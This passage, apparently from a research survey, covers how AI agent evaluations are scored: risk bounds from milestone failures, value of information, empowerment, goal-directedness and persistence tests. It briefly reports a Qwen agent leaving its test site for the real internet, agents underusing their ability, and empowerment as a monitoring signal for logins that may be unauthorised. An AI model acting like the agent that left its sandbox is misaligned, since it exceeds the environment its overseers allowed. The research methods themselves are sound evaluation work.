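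The calculation starts with the highest success rates that are still plausible after 40 failures in 40 attempts. An agent that passes each milestone with probability p would fail all 40 attempts with probability (1 − p)^40. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit is the value of p that makes this equal 0.025, which is 0.088.

An attempt here is a single try at one milestone, so completing the task takes at least four attempts. If failures reset progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which can begin at B − 3 points in a sequence of B attempts. The risk is then at most (B − 3) × p⁴, where p⁴ is about 0.00006. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk is the chance of at least four successes in B attempts.

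| Attempts | Highest risk if failures reset progress | Highest risk if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 169 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

The same clean record therefore supports a claim of at most 1% risk for up to 169 attempts if failures reset progress, but for only 10 if they don't. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raises the 169 to 185.

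Whether failures reset progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. To support a claim that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures without a success if failures reset progress, and about 16 million if they don't. Many real tasks are in between, because an agent can save its progress at some points but not others.

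All of these limits depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The clean sheet doesn't test this assumption, which could fail if the agent learns from its failures or if several milestones depend on the same lucky circumstance. Suppose 8.8% of an agent's targets have a weak password that opens both of two protected systems. If each system were tested on fresh targets, the agent would succeed 8.8% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives a 0.8% chance of entering both. The true chance is 8.8%, because the same password opens both systems.

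The limits also assume that the four milestones are the only route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues found that agents often succeed in other ways, even on tasks chosen for their fixed order. Evaluators who want to rely on a clean result should therefore also run the complete task without milestones and look for unexpected routes.

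## Scoring instrumental actions: information, tools and open options

Milestones miss some useful instrumental actions, especially those that only provide information. If the train agent compares prices on a second website and finds that its first choice was the cheapest, it books the same ticket it would have booked anyway, but the comparison may still have been its best available move. Milestones can also reward unnecessary actions. If "obtains the administrator password" is on the list, an agent gets credit for doing so even if the rest of the task never requires the password.

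Planning research deals with the first problem by separating what an action changes from the information it gives the agent. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) gives the example of an inspection that informs the agent but has no material effects. If the planner recorded the information as an effect, it could not distinguish a plan that makes something true from a plan that finds out whether it is true.

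An instrumental action's value for the goal at hand can differ from its usefulness across many possible goals. Suppose a traveller's goal is equally likely to be any of ten destinations. A single ticket to one of them always works for that destination and never for the others, so its average value over the ten goals is 0.10. A day pass covers all ten, but buying it takes longer and makes the traveller miss the train 5% of the time, so its value is 0.95 for every goal. The day pass is better on average, but a traveller who already knows the destination does better with a single ticket there, which has a value of 1 for that goal.

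### The value of information

Suppose an agent has to book one of two trains. It thinks train A is cheaper with probability 0.6, and booking the cheaper train saves 10 euros. Without more information it should book A, for an expected saving of 6 euros. A perfect price check would let it always book the cheaper train, which raises the expected saving to 10 euros. The check is therefore worth 4 euros, or 3 after subtracting a cost of 1 euro.

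In general, the value of information before its cost is

VOI = E_y[ max_a E(U | a, y) ] − max_a E(U | a),

where U is the utility, a is the agent's choice and y is what it learns. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it in the same way, as the expected score of an ideally rational agent with the information minus its score without it. Information has value only if some possible result would change the agent's choice.

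A check that is right 80% of the time is worth less:

| Result of the check | Chance of this result | Chance that A is cheaper | Best choice | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is cheaper" | 0.56 | 0.86 | A | 8.6 |
| "B is cheaper" | 0.44 | 0.27 | B | 7.3 |

The check saves 8 on average, or 7 after its cost of 1. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would be worthless, because the agent could do no better than book A whatever the result. It has to be right more than 70% of the time to be worth its cost. An agent that was already 95% sure of train A would gain only 0.5 from even a perfect check, so it should book without checking.

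Free information never lowers the expected result of an agent that uses it correctly. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves this by noting that the agent could ignore the observation and act as before. But a language model may not use information correctly. An agent that pays for the perfect check and then books train A whatever the result has an expected saving of 5, so for this agent the check is worth −1. Evaluators should therefore score separately whether an agent gathers the right information and whether it acts on that information.

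Evaluators also have to avoid judging a check by its result. The perfect check confirms train A 60% of the time, and the agent loses 1. In the other 40%, it gains 9. The average gain is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 9 = 3, but an evaluator who looked at single runs would call most of these checks a waste.

A reference policy with full information makes the same mistake. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* shows that planners which assume full knowledge don't take actions whose only benefit is information, and are suboptimal whenever such an action would improve the expected result. If an evaluator compares the train agent with a reference that already has the prices, every price check looks like an error. The reference should use only information the agent could have at that point. Rollouts from a saved state have a similar problem, because the state fixes which train is cheaper. If it is train A, rollouts give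 the check a value of −1, however many the evaluator runs. To estimate the check's expected value, the evaluator needs many versions of the task, with train B cheaper in 40% of them.

Researchers also measure information gain, which is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty. The perfect price check gains 0.97 bits. An agent would gain a full bit by learning which of two equally likely colours the train is, but that wouldn't help anyone save money. For this reason, *Value of Information* (2026) uses value of information rather than information gain to study communication between agents and people. Information gain is still useful for detecting confusion. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that a misleading document can make a model less certain, so the realised gain is negative.

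To decide whether to ask a question, an agent can compare the expected reward of acting on the answer, minus a penalty for asking, with the expected reward of acting now. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses such a rule. An agent following it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that are useful only together, such as a locker's number and its code. The rule also relies on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is 95% sure train A is the right one, but is right only 60% of the time, can skip a check that would have increased its average reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats accurate probabilities as key to getting language models to explore sensibly.

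### Whether agents look for the information that matters

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff. The agent received a request and incomplete records. Before submitting a plan, it could question a simulated operator who knew the missing facts.

Nobody knows how likely an unrecorded fact is, so the researchers used a worst-case measure that needs no probabilities. They scored plans from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that cannot be carried out. The regret of a missing fact h is then

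Δ_h = min over plans x of max{ loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }.

A regret of 0 means one plan is best whether or not the fact holds. For example, in a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so its regret is 0 once the agent knows the other facts.

Many useful facts were paired with a similar fact that didn't affect the best plan. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best plan, while vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts equally often, but an agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn the first more often. The regret of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. A 25-minute limit on rides had a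 regret of 0 by itself and 0.141 once the other facts were known.

Before their first plan, the three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for useful facts disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on those tasks than on the smaller ones, 11.2 per task, but still learned only 37% of the useful facts. Its average loss over all tasks was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it received every fact at the start, so it could solve most of the problems once it had the information.

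The final plans show much less of this. After a rejection, agents could revise their plan up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, but rejections helped it reduce its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues therefore score the first plan to measure asking and the final plan to measure recovery.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because regret is calculated using the true fact, which the agent doesn't know when it chooses its question. Asking about vehicle 2 could have been reasonable even though the answer turned out not to matter, since the plan might have changed if the vehicle had been due back at 9:00. The operator also refused general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful colleague would answer. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

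In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested smaller models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which did barely better than chance at Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves. On a scale where 1 means capturing all the available value of information, Mistral scored 0.43, compared with 0.33 to 0.41 for random play. Qwen first scored 1.00, but only because it always played the same way. When it had a record of earlier games, its play varied and it scored 0.39.

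### Needed and useless keys

A similar question for tools is whether an agent gets one when it needs it and leaves it alone otherwise. Arghal and colleagues tested this with the keys in their grids, after measuring how well GPT-OSS-20B navigated without keys.

The model attempted ten generated grids, ten times each, for every combination of five sizes and six wall densities. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the goal. The share of correct moves fell from 97.3% in 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% in 15 by 15 grids, and also fell with every increase in wall density. Moves far from the goal were less accurate too, but distance had an independent effect only in the larger grids.

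The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal, none of which made the grid harder. These changes made no significant difference in 300 pairs of grids, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as preferring to move right, which a rotation would have exposed.

When the agent needed the key to open a locked door, its success rate was 100% and 98.7% of its moves were correct. But the prompt explained that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, so the result shows that the model can carry out an instrumental step, not that it can discover one.

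The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs without a door, but this did little harm to its performance, since only about 3% of its moves were incorrect and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. Of the incorrect moves, 75% went towards the key, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong move would do the same, which could easily be half the time in a small grid. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, but the instructions about keys in the prompt could also have drawn the model's attention to the key. Repeating the test without these instructions would help separate the two explanations.

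Probes of the model's internal activations show what information it had. The classifier that reconstructed the map identified 75.7% of the squares correctly in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear one. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but represented walls poorly. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%, while a second classifier's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Predictions of five or more moves were better before the reasoning, but still poor, with all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases (random guessing would get 0.1%). Reasoning seems to replace a rough map and plan with clearer information about the next move.

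These classifiers don't show that the model uses the information they detect. To test this, the researchers copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers always did. The classifiers therefore can't be used to determine why the model went for the useless key.

The agent could see the whole map in all of these tests, so it had nothing to gain from looking around. Arghal and colleagues had also tried grids in which fog hid every square the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already discovered, and more reasoning effort didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because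 they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. The high scores in the main study therefore don't extend to tasks in which the agent has to gather information.

### From evidence to a preserved option

Keeping an option open is also often instrumental. Suppose a fixed ticket costs 40 euros, a refundable one costs 45, and the traveller will cancel with probability 0.2. The expected cost is 40 euros for the fixed ticket and 0.8 × 45 = 36 euros for the refundable one. In the 80% of cases where the traveller goes, the extra 5 euros look wasted, just as a confirming price check does. The 2024 business tasks rewarded this kind of foresight but scored only the final profit.

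Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, scored the steps that lead to a preserved option. They simulated eight people's lives for 60 days each, with 24 issues per person, such as an insurer reporting a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The agent received no list of issues. It had to discover them in daily events and records, and act before each deadline. For each issue it could earn six points:

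1. **Source access.** It opened a relevant record.
2. **Risk identified.** It named the specific problem.
3. **Grounded.** It had already obtained the evidence for its judgement.
4. **Timely.** It made the grounded judgement while there was still time to respond.
5. **Action delivered.** It took a suitable, permitted action, and the recipient accepted it.
6. **Outcome.** Later feedback confirmed that the user's option was safe or the issue resolved.

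Each of points 3 to 6 requires the previous point. In one run, a contractor's receipt showed a commercial software plan, but the software showed a personal one. The agent had both records by day 8 and asked the licensing desk to reconcile them, which earned the first five points. The desk returned the request because it lacked a case reference. The agent corrected it on day 10, and confirmation on day 11 earned the sixth point. In the same run, two requests about a mismatched business name were accepted but never led to a resolution, so that issue earned only five points.

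Each system attempted all 192 issues three times:

| System | Source access | Risk identified | Grounded | Timely | Action delivered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (in Codex) | 85.1% | 80.7% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
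| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

DeepSeek opened relevant records for more issues than Astra but resolved fewer. Astra acted on 88% of its timely judgements, DeepSeek on 73% and Grok on 56%. When both Astra and DeepSeek noticed conflicting records of a person's weekly availability, Astra obtained permission and requested a correction, while DeepSeek saved a note and waited for the record holder to become available. But Astra ran in a different agent program from the other five, so its lead may not be entirely due to the model. DeepSeek's success rate also ranged from 33% to 57% across its three attempts.

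Counting instrumental actions would have been misleading. Qwen made 12,553 tool calls and Claude Fable 5.1 made 8,049, but they resolved almost the same number of issues (206 and 208 of 576). About 44% of Qwen's extra calls reported risks or set reminders to watch for something. These calls are useful only if the agent later acts on them.

A saved note can also do harm. When an office rejected a request for a rent review, Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved an instruction to retry once the record arrived. Five days later Qwen was still waiting, although the rejection hadn't asked for another record. To study such errors, the researchers gave an older model, Qwen3-Max, notes that wrongly forbade it to contact someone. Qwen3-Max made an accepted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note and in all 60 with a corrected one.

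In 49.5% of failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. To test the value of missing information in other failures, the researchers restored saved states from Gemini's failed runs, supplied the missing facts and let the model continue. At two of these states, all three continuations succeeded with the added facts, compared with none of three without them. At a third state, most of the outcomes were too uncertain to score. This is a rollout estimate of the value of information for one agent, but it doesn't show how many failures more information would prevent, because the researchers chose the states themselves.

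Two judge models decided which actions earned points. They agreed on 99% of judgements about whether the agent had identified the problem and had evidence for it, and on 92% of judgements about whether an action was suitable, so the scoring is less certain for the later stages than for the earlier ones.

### Empowerment

All the measures so far need a known goal. Empowerment instead measures how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens later. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the classical definition for a state s:

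E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s), with I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, and H is entropy. The first entropy term is high if many different states can follow, and the second is low if each action has a predictable result. A ticket machine whose four buttons open four different pages gives an agent log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If every button opened one of the four pages at random, the agent could still see all four pages, but its empowerment would be 0.

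Because classical empowerment takes a maximum, it depends only on the situation, not on what the agent does. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) instead measures effective empowerment, which uses the agent's actual policy and looks a random number of steps ahead. An agent that always presses the same button has an effective empowerment of 0, even though its classical empowerment at the machine is 2 bits.

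Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well for text, because the same state can have many descriptions. The EELMA method converts observations and actions into numerical vectors, then trains a network to identify which of several candidate observations actually followed, where the others come from other runs. The network scores each candidate once with only the current observation and once with the agent's action as well. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

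In small games where the researchers could calculate the true value, the estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with it. When they reworded the descriptions, the typical error in a grid game was 0.05 bits with EELMA and 0.30 bits with direct counting.

Empowerment tracked task reward well on three of the four websites in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, an online shop, it had no clear relationship with reward. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39, but simple measures of how much an agent's behaviour varied reached 0.16 at best.

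The reward in these comparisons also depends on speed, because later successes earn less. On the Reddit-like forum, o3 completed 17% of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, but o3 had slightly lower empowerment (0.39 against 0.42 bits). An evaluator who used empowerment to predict success would have ranked these two models wrongly.

Song and colleagues found several reasons why high empowerment doesn't always mean progress. In the shop, agents could already reach the relevant pages, but they probably struggled to reason about prices. On the forum, one Qwen model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. It could reach many different pages there, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its task. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models had the highest empowerment because they made up many invalid tool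 calls and received many different error messages.

The theory behind the measure explains part of this. Empowerment gives a lower bound on average reward if the goals are spread evenly over all possible states. But a user has one goal, and most states are irrelevant to it. Even the useless key in the grids could increase an agent's empowerment, because picking it up changes the recorded state from "not carrying a key" to "carrying a key".

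Empowerment may be more useful for finding actions that give an agent wide access. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel, and it succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. (These are estimates, which can fall below zero even though true empowerment can't.) Nobody had marked the login as important, so a monitor could use such scores to find similar moments in other runs. The agent needed this login for its task, but an unauthorised login to the same panel would give it just as much control. To tell the two apart, the monitor would also have to know the agent's goal and permissions.

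## Telling missing ability from unused ability

Suppose a booking agent skips a price check that would have saved its user money. It may be unable to use the price-comparison website, or it may be able to use the site but book without checking it. Its score is the same in both cases, although a developer would fix the two faults differently. Arghal and colleagues left the fog-covered grids out of their main study because of this ambiguity.

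Evaluators can start by checking whether the agent attempted the task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) did this for document editing. Models ignored the instruction, returned nothing or made up their output in only 3.0% of steps, so the low scores mostly reflect failed attempts. But an agent can attempt a task and still use only part of its ability, for example by measuring something once when it could have measured it ten times.

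### Predicting the whole from the parts

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, their measure requires an estimate of what the model is able to do. They test each relevant ability in a small task of its own, simulate how well an agent with those abilities would do if it used them fully, and compare the model's actual result with the simulated one:

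GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π_c in Π_c of E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀]).

This normalised score uses a random policy, π₀, as the baseline and the model's own best performance as the reference. Π_c is the set of all policies with the model's level of ability, c.

In the two-block tower task described earlier, the agent can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To test measuring ability alone, the researchers ask the model for the height of a single block and record how far off its estimate is. They then simulate full use of this ability:

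1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's tower-building runs.
2. For each block, draw one of the errors the model made in the separate measuring test and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks with the largest estimates and record how tall they really are together.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record their combined height as the baseline.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

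For example, suppose the blocks are 9.4, 8.8 and 8.1 cm tall and the simulation draws errors of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.4 cm. The estimates are then 9.3, 8.3 and 8.5 cm. The simulated agent picks the first and third blocks and builds a tower of 17.5 cm, although 18.2 cm was possible. A model that measures badly can therefore be expected to build a shorter tower even when it fully uses its ability.

Now suppose that a model's towers average 16.5 cm with five blocks, that random pairs average 15.0 cm and that the simulated ceiling is 17.2 cm. The score is

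GD = (16.5 − 15.0)/(17.2 − 15.0) = 1.5/2.2 = 0.68.

The tallest possible towers would average 17.5 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Of the 1.0 cm shortfall, 0.3 cm is due to the model's limited measuring ability and 0.7 cm to ability it didn't use. A second model whose towers also average 16.5 cm, but which makes much larger measuring errors, might have a ceiling of 16.5 cm. It would score 1.00 because it did as well as its ability allowed.

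### The block-building experiments

Everitt and colleagues used four composite tasks, each of which combines several abilities.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, selecting the best |
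| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights at the start | All five |

The later simulations follow the same pattern. For example, five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways. If a model can list only six, the simulation draws six at random, adds the model's typical calculation errors and selects one of the six. In the two building tasks, the environment also replaced 20% of actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text 20% of the time.

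The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. These runs came mainly from smaller models, so excluding them could make those models look more goal-directed than they are if the excluded runs were also the least goal-directed.

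No model clearly reached a score of 1 on the Information Gathering or Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance. The models ranked similarly on all four tasks, so the score probably measures something more general than skill at one task.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. This matters because a single reading of a 9 cm block has a standard error of 0.9 cm, which is larger than the average gap of 0.83 cm between one block and the next tallest when there are five blocks. Nine readings would reduce the error to 0.3 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a suboptimal arrangement from the readings it had.

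Taking fewer measurements is not always a mistake, however. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. It built the best possible tower with an average of 2.5 measurements per block. A model can choose the right blocks for the tower without knowing their heights as precisely as the separate measuring test requires. The height of the finished tower is therefore better evidence of whether a model used its ability than the number of measurements is. Most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed.

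The results for Plan and Execute show how goal-directedness differs from performance. No model did this task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores because they built almost as well as expected from their results on separate tests. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

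A longer conversation could also have caused the drop in performance. To test this, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models estimated the height of each block and then built the tower, so the conversation was at least as long as in the full task. They generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in some of the longer conversations.

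A commenter in *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, considers the measure mostly saturated because Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%, while Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fall short. Both descriptions fit the results, but the commenter is right that these tasks leave little room to show whether newer models are more goal-directed. The method also works only for tasks whose results can be calculated from the results of their parts, which excludes most real work.

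The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Such reasoning is now standard in frontier models, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Tests of persistence

Psychologists often measure motivation by how long people keep working at a task. In a progressive ratio task, participants have to do more and more work for the same reward and can stop at any time. In an anagram persistence test, participants try to solve anagrams, some of which have no solution. Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea in two ways.

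In the falling-tower test, the agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height. The agent can then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more also had higher goal-directedness scores. The second test counts how many readings a model takes before it submits the height of a single block. Each further reading adds less information than the last, much as each reward in a progressive ratio task requires more work. The median number of readings also matched the goal-directedness scores, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers used the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which can be mistaken for persistence.

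More persistence doesn't always help a model reach its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models on a task from research on human persistence, in which players fill nets to complete goals. After a switch, GPT-5 chose the best option as efficiently as people did, but it stuck with its current goal for longer and filled fewer nets on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as people.

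Stopping early can be sensible when continuing takes a lot of effort. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ends a run when the model predicts it cannot succeed. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. An agent that gives up when its tower falls may likewise have concluded, correctly or not, that the next one will fall.

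A wrong conclusion of this kind is easy to mistake for a lack of motivation. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that language models abandon a research idea after one negative result, and attributes this to a lack of drive. But it also explains that the system doesn't know how often first experiments fail because of a simple bug. A system without that knowledge might stop even if it used everything it knew. The account is anecdotal. The two explanations could easily be tested by telling the model how often such bugs make first experiments fail.

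### Motivational prompts

If a model has unused ability, encouragement might bring it out. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in Information Gathering, and in another condition told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model still did far worse than its measuring ability allowed.

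*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such messages on five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Messages that called the task meaningless or hopeless made answers shorter and worse in every model. Encouraging messages had mixed effects, and threatening a loss of money usually worked better than promising a gain. The result for discouraging messages is partly ambiguous, because one of them stated that there was "no point in trying hard", and a model that then writes less may be following an instruction.

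Before each task, Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation. These ratings correlated at about 0.33 with answer quality, as scored by a judge model. But the ratings can't separate motivation from ability, because some tasks were impossible for a language model, and models also gave lower ratings to tasks they judged themselves less able to do.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Offering payment for correct answers did not significantly change the accuracy of the 23 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But there was little room for extra effort to show, because average accuracy was at least 90% on four of the tasks even without an offer, and every answer, including the model's reasoning, was limited to 2,048 tokens.

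If encouragement improves a model's performance, that is good evidence of unused ability, because the model must already have been able to do better. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence of full effort, since the encouragement may just have been ineffective.

### Whether the simulated ceiling is right

The goal-directedness score is only as accurate as its ceiling, which assumes, among other things, that the agent understands how the subtasks combine. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach. But in three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

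A model may understand the plan and still be unable to carry out all of it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Some decisions arise only in the middle of a combined task, so even perfect accuracy on single skills doesn't determine what a model will do at those points.

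For the tower task, one such decision is when to stop measuring. *CaRT* (2025) treats this as an ability that language models have to learn, because it requires estimating how useful more information would be. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a test where an agent delegated work to one of two partners in each of 50 rounds. Agents usually settled on one partner within a few rounds without comparing the two, and kept it even when it was the worse one.

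Leading the Gemini models through the subtasks does not rule out this explanation, because the researchers' prompts also organised the work for them. A more direct test would give the agent the full task and add only the advice to take nine readings of each block. If its towers then reached the ceiling, its problem was in deciding how much to measure, not in measuring or building. The test would not show whether the agent couldn't tell how many readings it needed or could tell but didn't take them.

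The method also assumes that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model doesn't fully use its ability even in the short measuring test, the ceiling will be too low. Suppose more patient measuring would have raised the ceiling in the earlier example from 17.2 to 17.4 cm. The model's score would then be 1.5/2.4 = 0.63 instead of 0.68. This probably happens in practice, because Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in that same test as a measure of persistence. The score is therefore most likely to overstate the goal-directedness of the least persistent models.

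A third difficulty is that training may have given the model goals that compete with the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention keeping answers short and finishing quickly, both of which conflict with measuring a block many times. They argue that the score is still useful, because people also weigh their goals against others, such as saving energy. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how strongly a model pursues the user's goal. But a low score doesn't show that the model pursues goals weakly in general, since it may be pursuing a competing goal, such as brevity, very effectively.

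In Ma and Liu's *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, but 988 when also told to be as detailed and lengthy as possible, so it was clearly able to write the longer essay. The study is very small, and Ma and Liu also changed how randomly the model chose its words. They suggest that training for conciseness may be one cause of the shorter essay. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks can also make agents worse at exploring their environment.

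A score above 1 means the model did better than its separate tests predicted. It may have put more effort into the larger task, noticed an early mistake while working on a later step, or used a better method than the simulation assumes, such as remeasuring only the two tallest blocks. Chance can also produce a score slightly above 1. If the score stays clearly above 1 over many runs, the ceiling is too low, and the evaluator should not treat the excess as unusually strong goal pursuit.

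### Knowing about a problem and acting on it

Newer studies look for the same gap using different tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four recent models in the role of purchasing manager for an electronics importer. Over 26 simulated weeks, the agent had to notice hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and order enough stock without spending too much. The agent had to explain every order in writing so that a judge model could check whether it had recognised the problem.

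Deb and Krishnan scored the agent's costs on a scale set by two reference policies. The lower reference orders by a fixed rule and ignores all warning signs. The upper reference calculates the probability of each hidden problem from the same weekly information the agent receives. An agent's skill score is 0 if it spends as much as the lower reference and 1 if it spends as little as the upper reference.

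In one scenario, the cost was $9,101 with the fixed rule, $6,932 with the upper reference and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5, so the model's skill was (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26. Each model played 50 scenarios once.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
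| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models recognised most problems, usually within a week, yet two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignores every warning. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port but counted 104 units in transit as usable supply, although the congestion was holding them up. It ordered nothing and ran out of stock. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake, responding to a two-week canal closure with so many orders and extra fees that its skill was −1.45.

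The shortage rate doesn't show which model acts best on its knowledge. Every model had more shortages in the weeks it diagnosed correctly than in those it missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to handle. An agent can also avoid shortages by overspending.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that models fail mainly at acting on correct beliefs. This fits with *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), which probed models' internal activations and found that most mismatches between needing a tool and calling it arose after the model had represented the need. But a model may know that the port is congested and still lack the ability to work out how much to order. The upper reference also uses the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a general description.

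To measure unused ability, an evaluator could tell the model exactly which problems exist and ask it only for the right order. The model's errors in that test and in recognising problems would together give a ceiling for that model, as in the block-building study. The upper reference in *STOCKTAKE* is the same for every model, so a score of 1 there doesn't show that a model used all its ability. Of the 196 runs with a skill score, 33 scored above 1, partly because the reference makes the best decisions on average, not in every scenario.

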